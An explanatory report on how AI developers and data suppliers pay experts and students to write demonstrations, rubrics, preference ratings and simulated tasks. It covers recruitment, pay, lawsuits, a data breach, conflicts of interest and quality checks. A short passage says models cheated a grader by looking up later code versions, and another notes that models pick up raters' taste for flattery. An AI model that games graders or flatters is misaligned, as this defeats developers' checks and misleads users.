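# Paying experts to produce AI training material: recruitment, conflicts of interest and effects on model values

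## What experts produce and how it enters training

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, pay people to write, grade and select some of the material the models learn from. Data suppliers, such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake AI, recruit people and sell their work to developers. In this report, a contributor is anyone who does this work, whether a surgeon or a student, and a rater is a contributor who compares or scores a model's answers.

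Gold reported in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (CNN, February 2026) that tens of thousands of experts were working with Mercor, some of them earning hundreds of dollars an hour. Software engineers are the most sought after, followed by specialists in finance, medicine and law. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook told Gold that the industry was worth at least $17 billion.

Models learn which answers count as good from the material these experts produce. In medicine or law, competent people disagree about which answers are good, and some of them also have a financial or professional reason to favour one answer over another.

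### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Training happens in stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

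A developer can commission or license text for pretraining. The model is trained to predict this text like any other document, with no score attached, and a few thousand expert pages are a tiny share of the pretraining data. Most of the paid expert work that people in the industry describe happens after pretraining.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The classic paid contribution is the demonstration, in which a contributor receives a prompt and writes the answer a good assistant would give. The model learns to predict that answer token by token. Developers don't train the model to predict the prompt, so it learns to answer questions rather than write them. This process trains the model to imitate everything in the answer, including its tone, its caveats and what the contributor declines to discuss.

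Soon after ChatGPT's release, human-written datasets of only about 10,000 examples were state of the art. Lambert says strong models now write better demonstrations at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Developers have shifted their spending on human work toward prompts and tasks at the edge of what models can do. Experts who would once have written answers are now more likely to write questions and the tests used to check a model's answers.

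### Preference comparisons

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This stage can use much less computing than pretraining. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Lambert expects reinforcement learning's share of computing to keep growing.

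In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from preference comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the procedure into four steps. First, raters rank answers. The developer then combines their judgments where several people rated the same answers. A second model, called the reward model, learns from the results to give any answer a score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher.

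The usual reward model rests on a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x preferred to y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Here x and y are the two answers, r(x) and r(y) are the scores the reward model gives them, and P is the predicted probability that a rater will pick x over y. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, P is 0.5. If x leads by 1, P is 0.73, and if x leads by 2, it is 0.88. P depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. A high score therefore means that an answer is better than the alternatives, not that it is good. The raters' choices are also relative, so when both answers are wrong, the less wrong one is preferred.

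During training, each recorded choice adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored that answer 1 point higher than the alternative, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point lower. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty, which brings them into line with what raters preferred.

The formula has no term for a rater's reasons. A doctor may pick an answer because it is accurate, because it is short, or because it recommends a drug whose maker pays her, but only her choice of x over y is recorded. In Anthropic's early work, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the researchers discarded its strength by reducing each mark to a win or loss. Lambert warns that raters' liking for length, formatting and flattery easily passes into the finished model.

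Language models now supply many of these comparisons too. Leading developers do not disclose how they divide the work between people and models, though Lambert reports that they still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a weighted list of criteria that gives the reasons for a score. Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, works on medical questions and answers through Mercor. Gold gives the example of a parent who asks whether a child with a cough or fever should see a doctor. Mercor's experts consult colleagues in their field, write a rubric and use it to grade the model's answers. The grades then go back into training.

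Suppose a physician writes a question of this kind. A two-year-old has had a fever since last night, and the parent wants to know what to do. Her rubric has three criteria:

- The answer lists the signs that call for urgent care, such as trouble breathing (weight 5).
- The answer explains how to look after the child at home (weight 3).
- The answer uses calm, plain language (weight 2).

One answer lists the warning signs in calm language but leaves out home care. It meets the first and third criteria, so it scores (5 + 2)/(5 + 3 + 2), or 7/10.

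Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this calculation as the reward when they trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. The physician does no further work after writing the rubric. A second language model checks, yes or no, whether each answer from the model in training meets each criterion. In this study, the model in training produced 16 answers to each prompt. The training method compares the scores of these answers, so a score of 0.7 makes an answer more likely in future if the average is 0.5, but less likely if the average is 0.9.

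Swapping the first two weights, so that home care counts 5 and the warning signs 3, lowers the score of the answer above to 5/10. A rival answer that explains home care calmly but omits the warning signs rises from 5/10 to 7/10, so training now favours it. Both rubrics are consistent with the same medical facts. A physician who once saw a parent miss meningitis will probably choose the original weights, while a colleague whose emergency department is full of mildly feverish children may choose the swapped ones. In setting the weights, each physician makes a value judgment about which failure is worse, before any model has answered.

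Gunjal and colleagues set their own weights by hand, giving 1.0 to an essential criterion, 0.7 to an important one, 0.3 to an optional one and 0.9 to avoiding a known pitfall. They also tried a version in which the judging model read the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential", and gave a single mark. That version performed best overall. It needs no numerical weights, but nobody can inspect how the judging model weighs the criteria.

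The rule for combining criteria into a score is also a choice. The fever rubric could have a fourth criterion, also of weight 5, that the answer must not recommend a dangerous dose of medicine. If the first answer broke it, a weighted sum would still award 7/15. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which puts negative weights on undesirable properties, would give the same score. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on training models to answer questions about images, instead treats a confirmed pitfall as a veto that removes all credit for what the answer got right.

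A person may not have to write the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested them on 1,000 others. Training on the physicians' rubrics produced a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics that a language model wrote when given a reference answer and 32.0% for rubrics it wrote without one. Fine-tuning on expert answers produced only 20.4%, but the test is scored with physicians' rubrics, which favors models trained on rubrics. The differences among the three kinds of rubric are small and come from one small model. Still, the results suggest that expert judgment can reach a model through a reference answer, even when a language model writes the rubric.

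### Simulated work tasks

Some newer material imitates a whole piece of office work. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered input from 18 people at developers and at firms that build such material. They describe an environment as the software in which a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task consists of an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region from raw data, and a grader that checks whether the model succeeded. The grader may be a program that compares the result with a reference solution, or a language model that applies a rubric.

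Mercor, Surge and Handshake used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now also sell environments and tasks. Scale AI tells its customers that models "increasingly need to learn through trial and error" in realistic simulations. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but Barber and Denain's interviewees also reported strong growth, especially in routine business software. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000.

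The founder of one such firm told Barber and Denain that people who write tasks need knowledge of the field more than machine-learning skill. The expert has to set the difficulty so that the model sometimes succeeds, perhaps once in 64 or 128 attempts, because it learns nothing if every attempt fails. The expert also has to write a grader that the model cannot satisfy by cheating. In one known case, models found the fix for a programming bug by looking up later versions of the code. Even without cheating, a model can pass with work that falls short of good. An engineer would call some programs better designed than others that pass the same tests, but a grader that checks only the tests gives them all full marks.

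Developers can use a finished task to train a model by reinforcement learning, to test models, or to collect successful attempts for a model to imitate. Suppliers often do not know which use a developer intends, and one founder said the question would be "pretty hard to answer". The contributor who wrote the task presumably knows even less.

### Conflicts of interest

Medicine has long had to deal with paid judgment. In *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, defined a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will improperly sway how a professional judges or acts on a primary one.

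Primary interests include the welfare of patients and the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, students or colleagues. Most are legitimate, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. The conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it, so saying that a physician has one is not a judgment of her character.

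Several parties have an interest in a piece of training material. The developer needs a model that customers will use and pay for, and the data supplier needs the next contract. The contributor is earning a fee and may also have another employer, clients, or a profession with its own rules. When two of a contributor's duties both have a claim to come first, the National Academies call this a conflict of obligation rather than a conflict of interest. The user, in this case the parent of the feverish child, relies on the answer and never sees the rubric.

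Suppose the physician in the rubric example owns shares in a company that sells video consultations, and she adds a criterion of weight 5 that the answer recommends a video consultation. The shares give her a conflict of interest, and would do so even if she had chosen a weight of 1 or left the criterion out. Proving bias requires evidence that the shares influenced her judgment. Once a secondary interest has distorted a decision, the National Academies no longer treat the matter as mainly a conflict of interest, and it may be misconduct or a kickback. She might also have made an honest mistake, such as misreading a guideline. Or she might sincerely favor video consultations, perhaps because her patients live two hours from the nearest clinic, and would recommend them even if she had never owned a share.

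In all these cases the rubric can contain the same sentence and the same number. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, so it is more practical for them to look at the circumstances: how much money is involved, how long and close the relationship is, how much discretion the person has, how many people a bad decision would affect, and whether anyone independent reviews it. A contributor who sets a rubric's weights has a good deal of discretion, and the result can affect a great many people if the model is widely used.

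The idea of a primary interest transfers less easily from medicine, because a doctor's primary interest is fairly settled, while a rater's depends on what the developer has hired the rater to do. Coyne describes three roles. Some raters stand in for the developer and apply its views to cases it has no time to judge. If they depart from those views, however sincerely, the developer can overrule their ratings. Other raters supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, so their expertise matters, as does any reason they have to distort the truth. In the third role, raters form a representative group with authority to decide how a model should behave, and the developer needs them to express their own preferences.

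Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write rubrics that would make a model funnier. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that the work really needed experts who understand how humour varies from place to place. A rubric can carry one group's taste into a model even if the people who wrote it made no errors and had no outside interests.

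## How developers recruit experts and students

Developers mostly leave the search for physicians, lawyers and comedians to data suppliers. A developer may order training material after finding that its model cannot handle a task. *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives an example from the oil and gas industry, in which the supplier Handshake looks for people who have done the job and builds simulated tasks from their work.

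Three of the main suppliers worked in recruitment before they sold training data. Mercor matched foreign engineers with technology companies, micro1 sold an AI recruiting service, and Handshake ran a job site for students and new graduates. When developers asked for experts, all three could already find and screen candidates, so their pools started with people who were looking for work.

### From advertisement to contract

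Katya (a pseudonym), a former freelance journalist, had moved into content marketing and then lost that work to AI. Josh Dzieza tells her story in a feature that 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). She clicked on a LinkedIn advertisement from a firm called Crossing Hurdles for copywriting work at $45 an hour or more. It led to a Mercor page with instructions to turn on her camera and talk to an AI interviewer named Melvin. She thought it looked extremely suspicious and closed the tab.

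Many job seekers have had the same reaction. Mercor pays a $250 bonus for each successful referral, and according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, this has contributed to a flood of LinkedIn postings and to speculation about a scam. A few weeks later, Katya was still unemployed when she got a message inviting her to apply, and this time she did the interview.

Melvin seemed to have read her CV and asked specific questions about it. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, describes a similar experience in El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. When she talked about one of her cases, the AI interviewer pressed her for more about the parent, much as a human supervisor would. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, describes Mercor's interviews as structured 20-minute video assessments.

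The Turkish news site bianet reports that suppliers' AI interviewers also count candidates' filler words and words per minute, and treat cadence and enunciation as signs of logical thinking. If so, the interviews are a poor test of expertise, because an excellent surgeon may speak haltingly, particularly in her second or third language.

Katya received Mercor's offer by email some weeks later. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Mercor says the software checks that contractors are working during the hours they bill. The software is also meant to stop them from using AI to grade AI, which Mercor has caught some of them doing. The contracts also require secrecy. A communications expert whom bianet calls Victoria withheld her real name because of confidentiality clauses, and most of the workers Dzieza interviewed asked for pseudonyms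 because they feared retaliation.

### Assignment, review and dismissal

Mercor added Katya to a Slack channel where several hundred people were already working. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, with a demonstration and a rubric for each. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review.

Kozak's project divides the work similarly. Her team of 40 uses fictional cases to write instructions for a model, such as a request for the developmental history of a primary-school pupil who needs an individual education plan. The case file contains school records, a medical report and notes from interviews with the parents and the pupil. A second team reviews the model's answers and a third adds information. Kozak thinks hundreds of people work on the project, perhaps more.

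Nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. Managers spoke only of "the client". Some advertisements give a general purpose, such as one Mint found that sought dermatologists to help a healthcare company develop its "decision-support tools". A contributor can often guess more from the tasks. Still, a lawyer whose firm is suing a developer cannot declare that conflict of interest if she doesn't know the developer is the client. The supplier would have to ask about her interests and compare them with a client list she never sees.

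Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced in the channel that it was over. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor's next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the introductory video call began 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

Work can also run out before a contract ends. Victoria's client cut the time allowed for each task, and the project's workforce tripled. She had been billing twenty hours a week, but in her last two weeks she billed three hours in total and spent many more refreshing the page for new tasks. Longer service offers little protection either. A consultant who had spent two years on a project for the Russian company Yandex told bianet that he and the rest of the 30-person team learned by email that it was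 finished.

Developers' needs change abruptly, and short contracts let suppliers pass that uncertainty on to contributors. Suppliers can also lower pay between contracts. In November 2025, according to Futurism, contractors accused Mercor of dismissing them and then offering them a different project at a much lower hourly rate.

### How large the suppliers are

Counts of Mercor's workforce range from 30,000 to more than five million. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claims more than five million experts "in our network getting paid". According to the Swedish business site Dagens PS, he had earlier told *Fast Company* that the network held over 100,000. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a *New York Times* article by Lora Kelley, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors.

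Foody's five million experts cannot all be people Mercor has vetted and hired. According to bianet, the company claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, so hiring five million would require at least 250 million applicants, more than the number of people employed in the United States. His figure probably includes anyone who has created a profile. The 30,000 figure is a better estimate of how many people produce material.

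Suppliers usually quote gross revenue, which includes what they pay contributors. Handshake's AI business brings in about $1 billion a year, but 60% to 70% of that goes to its experts. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, gives both gross and net figures for micro1.

| Supplier | Gross revenue | Left after paying contributors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About $2 billion a year (June 2026) | – | bianet |
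| Handshake AI | About $1 billion a year (August 2026) | About $300 million | 虎嗅网 |
| Surge AI | More than $1 billion | – | Dagens PS |
| micro1 | $500 million a year (2026) | $150–200 million | Inc. Russia |

Mercor says it pays contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. That is nearly three-quarters of its gross revenue, which suggests that it keeps roughly a quarter, though the pay and revenue figures may come from different months. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November 2026, when it raised $750 million.

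Surge has grown without venture capital and has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, according to *Fast Company*. It supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Scale AI, in which Meta invested $14 billion in 2025, recruits contributors through its platforms Outlier and Remotasks. Prolific, a British platform, has a more mixed pool, and experts now make up 30% of its participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

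Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants to sell to Chinese developers, according to two people quoted in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Ali Ansari, micro1's founder, has said that his company does not sell to Chinese developers but that some of its competitors do, a contrast that favors his company.

### Advertised rates and actual earnings

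PYMNTS reports that recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. The $400 rate is exceptional even for a lawyer. Mercor's advertisements offer lawyers $60 to $150 an hour and doctors $110 to $250. Poets can earn up to $150.

Mercor gives $111 an hour as the average on its platform, while Foody has put it at about $125. Mercor also compiled data from several job sites and found an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers in general. The comparison makes Mercor look good, but it is plausible that Mercor pays more than is typical, since simple labelling pays $12 to $25 an hour.

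Contributors' income depends on their hours as well as their hourly rate. If Mercor pays $4 million a day to 30,000 people, each receives an average of about $133 a day, which is a little over an hour's work at $111 an hour. Some people presumably work long days while others do almost nothing, but the average suggests that most contributors do this work as a side job or only occasionally.

AI training can be a very good side job for people who, like Kozak and Melania Poonacha, don't depend on getting another project. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours a week of AI training as from 40 hours of helping real families. Poonacha, a hospital doctor in San Francisco, works 50 to 60 hours a week at her main job and adds about ten for Mercor on her days off.

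Other workers say they were paid far less than they were promised. Dagens PS cites a report by Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, on a company that recruited Swedish-speaking data labellers by promising at least €26 an hour. Workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. Another worker wrote in an online review that a company had accused them of cheating, which they denied, and closed their account with $3,000 of work unpaid. Complaints on review sites are hard to verify and come disproportionately from unhappy people, but they do show a risk that isn't apparent from an hourly rate, because the company that owes the money also decides whether the work was honest.

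### xAI's turn to specialists

xAI built a large team of its own. In September 2025 it had about 1,500 people, many of whom it called AI tutors, preparing and labelling data for its chatbot Grok. One Thursday night it asked them to take tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine before a deadline the next morning. More than 200 did. On the Friday night xAI dismissed at least 500 people, as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* relates from *Business Insider*'s reporting.

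xAI said in the email that it no longer needed most of its generalist tutors, whose work included annotating videos and writing assignments. They immediately lost access to the company's systems, but xAI promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November. Katya received no such pay when her project ended.

The next day xAI announced that it would immediately expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields including science, finance and medicine. Its website listed only 13 open tutor positions at the time, paying $45 to $100 an hour. Whether or not xAI reached its target, it had in one evening removed a third of the people who judged and prepared Grok's training material. A change that large can alter a model's answers even if the developer's written goals for the model stay the same.

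### Students

Handshake has about 30 million users and spent more than ten years helping students find their first jobs, a business that brings in just over $200 million a year. Its AI training business is much newer. Two people familiar with Handshake's finances told Julia Hornstein and Cory Weinberg of The Information that gross annualized revenue from AI training had been between $5 million and $10 million one year earlier. It reached $550 million in January 2026 and has since risen to nearly $1 billion. Handshake keeps about $300 million of that after paying its experts, which is still more than the student job business brings in.

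Handshake, a job site for students, calls its recruits fellows. They include master's and doctoral students as well as working professionals, in fields such as law, medicine, finance, engineering and chemistry. The site makes it easy to find suitable students because their profiles list what they study and how far along they are. A doctoral student in chemistry can write questions that few other people could answer, often has a flexible schedule, and will probably accept lower pay than a chemist with twenty years in industry.

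The pay can also attract experts. "Jen", who has a doctorate from an Ivy League university, tells her story in a documentary by the journalist Karen Hao, which Vermes summarises in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*. She had been working as a cashier and substitute teacher, living with her sister and relying on food stamps, when she saw a Mercor role for a "philosophy intelligence analyst" at $55 an hour, far more than she was earning. Two weeks after her first project began, a group message announced that the contract was ending.

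Students and recent graduates have few ways to push back against terms like these. In March 2026, unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.6%, one of the highest rates since 2013 outside the early pandemic, according to Hindustan Times' *The First Class of AI Natives Is Graduating. Offices Are Getting Ready*. Vaishali Hireraddi, a master's student in California, told Semafor for *The Class of 2026 is cooked* that she had applied for 500 jobs and received two offers, both unpaid. In this job market, students find it hard to turn down even two weeks of work at $55 an hour, and those who do are easy to replace.

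A student may use Handshake both to look for a permanent job and to earn money in the meantime. She may hesitate to complain about the paid work for fear of harming her job search, even if Handshake would never retaliate. Handshake is also developing software to grade model answers automatically, which could reduce its need for human graders.

*AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, July 2026) reports that some students have brought a proposed class action in a federal court in California. The suit accuses a company that recruits AI trainers of wrongly treating thousands of college students and others as independent contractors.

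### Employment status and the Mercor breach

In the United States, employees generally have a right to a minimum wage and overtime pay, while independent contractors do not. The distinction depends heavily on control, since a contractor is supposed to run her own business and decide how to do the work. The students allege in their suit that the company controlled their assignments, pay and methods, which would make them look more like employees.

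Other suppliers have faced similar claims. Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over misclassification, unpaid waiting time, intrusive monitoring of workers' screens and psychological harm from disturbing material. Surge faces class-action claims of misclassification and wage theft, bianet reports. In the seven months before its data breach, Mercor faced three class actions over its use of contractors. A settlement is not a finding that the company broke the law, so it remains unclear whether a supplier can set workers' tasks and monitor their screens while still classifying them as independent.

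If courts treated contributors as employees, suppliers might have to pay for waiting time like Victoria's, which would make it more expensive to keep hundreds of people on call. Lawsuits can also hurt a company that is already in trouble. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports, based on a letter to creditors, that Sama, which used to label data for both companies, is winding down and selling its assets.

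Recruitment produces sensitive data, as a breach at Mercor showed. In late March 2026 the company disclosed that hackers had got into its systems through an exploit linked to LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting software to language models. TechCrunch reviewed a sample of the allegedly stolen data. The sample included material referring to Slack messages, and videos that appeared to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems.

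By 23 April, contractors and others had filed at least seven class actions over the Mercor data breach, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). They allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data, and screenshots of workers' computers. The plaintiffs also allege that Mercor shared its monitoring of contractors with clients and used recorded interviews to train AI models. One suit claims it unlawfully shared background checks with partners. Mercor calls the claims speculative and strongly disputes them. It says it acted quickly to fix the breach, which also affected several other companies.

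If the plaintiffs are right about the interviews, some applicants contributed training material before anyone hired them, and perhaps without anyone ever paying them.

Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated the breach. Futurism suggests that Mercor's clients were mainly worried about revealing their training methods to competitors. This seems likely, since the contractors' tasks reveal what a developer is trying to improve. The breach did little visible damage to Mercor's growth. Its gross revenue had reached $2 billion a year by June, and its valuation rose from $10 billion to $20 billion by November.

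### Who is missing

The headcounts above do not break contributors down by country, first language or income, so their mix can only be inferred from the recruitment process. That process favours people who use LinkedIn, speak comfortably on camera, hold credentials that a supplier can check, accept surveillance software on their computers, and can start at short notice. A senior surgeon with a full list of patients can earn well without this work and may decide it isn't worth the trouble. Some busy doctors do join, as Poonacha's ten extra hours a week show, but people with secure, established careers are probably underrepresented.

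Other recruits need the money badly. In 2025, the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, found that 22% of the US data workers it studied had experienced homelessness, Vermes reports. Another study found that about 86% had struggled to pay their bills. These figures cover data workers in general and should not be applied to doctors earning $200 an hour, but Jen's case shows that people with doctorates can be in similar need.

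Some occupations may also be missing entirely from the pool of recruits. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations appear to any meaningful extent in a set of 29 public tests of AI systems. The share is high in computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) but low among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89) and in education and library work (9 of 62). The map covers test questions rather than the people who produce training material, but developers who care about these tests also buy training material, so they probably order little from occupations that never appear in the tests.

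A recruit's language and country matter most when the work calls for social judgment. On her second project, Katya rated conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English. Part of her job was to decide whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. Almost any fluent English speaker could have spotted its grammatical mistakes, but a teacher in Hanoi would have been better able to judge whether it was encouraging a shy learner or embarrassing him.

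## How pay and quality checks affect the work

Contributors who have the right knowledge may apply it more or less carefully, depending partly on how the supplier pays them and checks their work.

A physician could write a rubric about a feverish child from memory in an hour. Looking up the current guidance on fever medicine would take another half hour and would usually only confirm what she already thought.

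### What each payment rule rewards

Most of the rates that suppliers advertise are hourly. An hourly rate covers the physician's extra half hour, so she has no financial reason to skip it, but it would also cover another half hour in which she did very little. A supplier that pays by the hour can't tell from a timesheet whether she was careful or just slow, so it has a reason to watch her screen.

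A fixed price per task creates the opposite problem. If the rubric pays $150, she earns $150 an hour working from memory and $100 an hour if she looks up the guidance. The supplier no longer loses money when people work slowly, but it does when they rush. Where contributors pick their tasks from a shared list, a fixed price also draws them to the easy ones. Someone takes the case of a child with a cold within minutes, while the case of a child with a rare metabolic disease stays on the list. The supplier could pay more for hard cases, but someone would first have to work out which cases are hard.

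Some clients also set a time limit. When Victoria's client cut the time for each task, it also withheld pay for any task that ran over, bianet reports. Suppose the physician has 90 minutes and discovers after 80 that the guidance changed last spring. She gets paid if she hands in the old version, but loses pay for the whole task if she corrects it and runs over. The limit therefore hurts her most when her checking finds a problem. Victoria's team leaders also rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changed instructions, and waiting for an answer uses up a contributor's time.

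Developers also want hard questions. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems that are difficult enough to make the model fail. A developer or supplier can add a bonus for each failure. But a failure only means that the model's answer differs from the author's, which can happen because the question is hard, because its wording is ambiguous, or because the author's own answer is wrong. Unless a reviewer notices the ambiguity or error, the author gets the same bonus in all three cases, and an ambiguous question takes much less work to write than a hard one.

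### When honest work pays

A simple model shows how pay, job security and checking interact. A task pays the contributor w, and doing it honestly takes time and effort worth c to her. She could instead fake it, for example by guessing, which takes no time or effort. The supplier catches a faked task with probability p, and then she loses both w and future work worth L.

If she works honestly, she ends up with w + L − c. If she fakes the task, she keeps w + L only when nobody catches her, so she can expect (1 − p)(w + L). Honest work pays at least as well when

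p(w + L) ≥ c

Suppose w = 100 and c = 60. If future work is worth 200 (L = 200), honesty pays when 300p ≥ 60, so the supplier has to catch at least one fake in five (p ≥ 0.2). If there is no future work (L = 0), the supplier has to catch at least three in five (p ≥ 0.6), which is three times as many.

Checking for fake work costs money. If a reviewer earns the same rate as the author and spends as long on each task, reviewing one task in five adds $20 to the average cost of a $100 task, and reviewing three in five adds $60. A supplier that ends projects at two days' notice saves on wages between projects, but it should expect to spend some of that saving on reviewers or accept worse work.

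L also depends on the contributor's other options. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor who works for Mercor, told *Fast Company* that his hourly pay there matches his pay as a physician, so losing the work would cost him extra income but not his living. For someone living on food stamps, as Jen does, even an uncertain next project may be worth a lot. Poverty can make people careful, but a supplier that counts on this is relying on their fear. Victoria's colleagues worried openly that a single poorly rated task would end their contracts.

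The model leaves out conscience. Many doctors would look up the guidance even with nobody watching, because they would be ashamed to get a child's dose wrong. That shame can make honest work the better choice for them even when p is zero. The model is a better guide to marginal decisions, such as whether a tired contributor spends another half hour on the last task of the evening.

### What each check can catch

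A supplier can mix questions with known answers into the ordinary work. Suppose a batch contains 50 preference comparisons, and the supplier already knows the right choice in five. If the supplier dismisses anyone who gets even one of those five wrong, a rater who picks at random has a 97% chance of being dismissed. But an honest rater who is right 90% of the time also has a 41% chance of being dismissed.

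False accusations weaken the incentive to work honestly. If the supplier wrongly accuses an honest contributor with probability q, and the penalty is the same, honest work is the better choice when (p − q)(w + L) ≥ c. If the whole batch pays 100, the effort is valued at 60 and there is no future work to lose, the gap between p and q has to be at least 0.6. The strict rule catches more guessers but also accuses more honest raters, so the gap is only 0.56 and guessing is the better choice. If the supplier forgives one mistake, it catches 81% of guessers and accuses 8% of honest raters, which raises the gap to 0.73 and makes honest work the better choice again. The worker who lost $3,000 over an accusation of cheating may or may not have been honest, but colleagues who hear such stories will probably raise their own estimate of q.

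Test questions with known answers also work only where the answer is settled, so a supplier can use them to check whether a rater recognises a dangerous dose but not whether she recognises a kind tone. If the answer on file is out of date, the supplier will mark an expert wrong for following the new guidance.

Another check compares raters with one another. If four physicians prefer one answer and a fifth always seems to prefer the other, the fifth may be guessing, or she may know something the others don't, perhaps because she is the only paediatrician. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that standard training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Their method assumes that every comparison has a true preference. It estimates this preference and each rater's reliability together, over several rounds, and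 then gives contested comparisons less weight in training.

Scoring raters by how often they agree with one another is a sensible way to find people who click at random. But it doesn't check answers against an independent source of truth, so a specialist who is often right when the majority is wrong can get a low score. If the supplier also ties pay or dismissal to agreement, raters have a reason to pick the answer they expect others to pick. Scoring by agreement is also a weak defence against a group of raters who coordinate false answers to steer a model.

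Review by another expert can catch mistakes that comparing votes would miss, if the reviewer has enough time and roughly the same knowledge. But reviewers who are paid a fixed price per review have an incentive to approve work quickly, and they seldom have to explain an approval. Even conscientious reviewers notice errors more easily than omissions.

Screen monitoring records activity, so it helps the supplier check hours but is of little use for judging quality. A physician who thinks for ten minutes or consults a book looks idle, while one who scrolls through a web page looks busy. Monitoring may reveal a chatbot on her work computer, but not one on her phone. It can also strain workers. bianet cites research by the American Psychological Association in which monitored employees were nearly twice as likely to report that their job harmed their mental health. People in stressful jobs may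 be more likely to be monitored, so the software may not account for the whole difference.

### Contributors who hand in chatbot output

Chatbots have made faking work much easier. A random guess is wrong half the time on a two-way comparison, and a copied paragraph may turn up in a search. A chatbot's answer takes the contributor almost no effort, and because it is new text and often good, the reviewer has little reason to suspect it, which lowers p in the model.

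In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up study by the same three and others put the share at around 30% among workers given no instructions about using one. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. The summaries that workers wrote with a model's help were high-quality but resembled one another.

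Both studies date from the first year after ChatGPT's release, and the workers were doing small, low-paid jobs, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to today's physicians and lawyers, who earn more and have a professional reputation to lose. But today's models write far better answers than those of 2023, which makes copying them more tempting and harder to detect. Some of Mercor's expert contractors have let AI do their grading.

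Developers also train on machine text deliberately, so it is not harmful in itself. It becomes a problem when the developer mistakes it for a separate expert opinion. If a physician working as a rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, the developer records the chatbot's choice as the physician's. If five raters ask the same chatbot, their agreement will look like strong evidence even though it comes from a single source.

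A bonus for questions that models get wrong offers some protection against contributors who have chatbots write their questions, because a contributor can't simply ask a chatbot for a question that chatbots get wrong and its correct answer. But she can still ask for a confusing question and write the answer herself.

### Humanity's Last Exam

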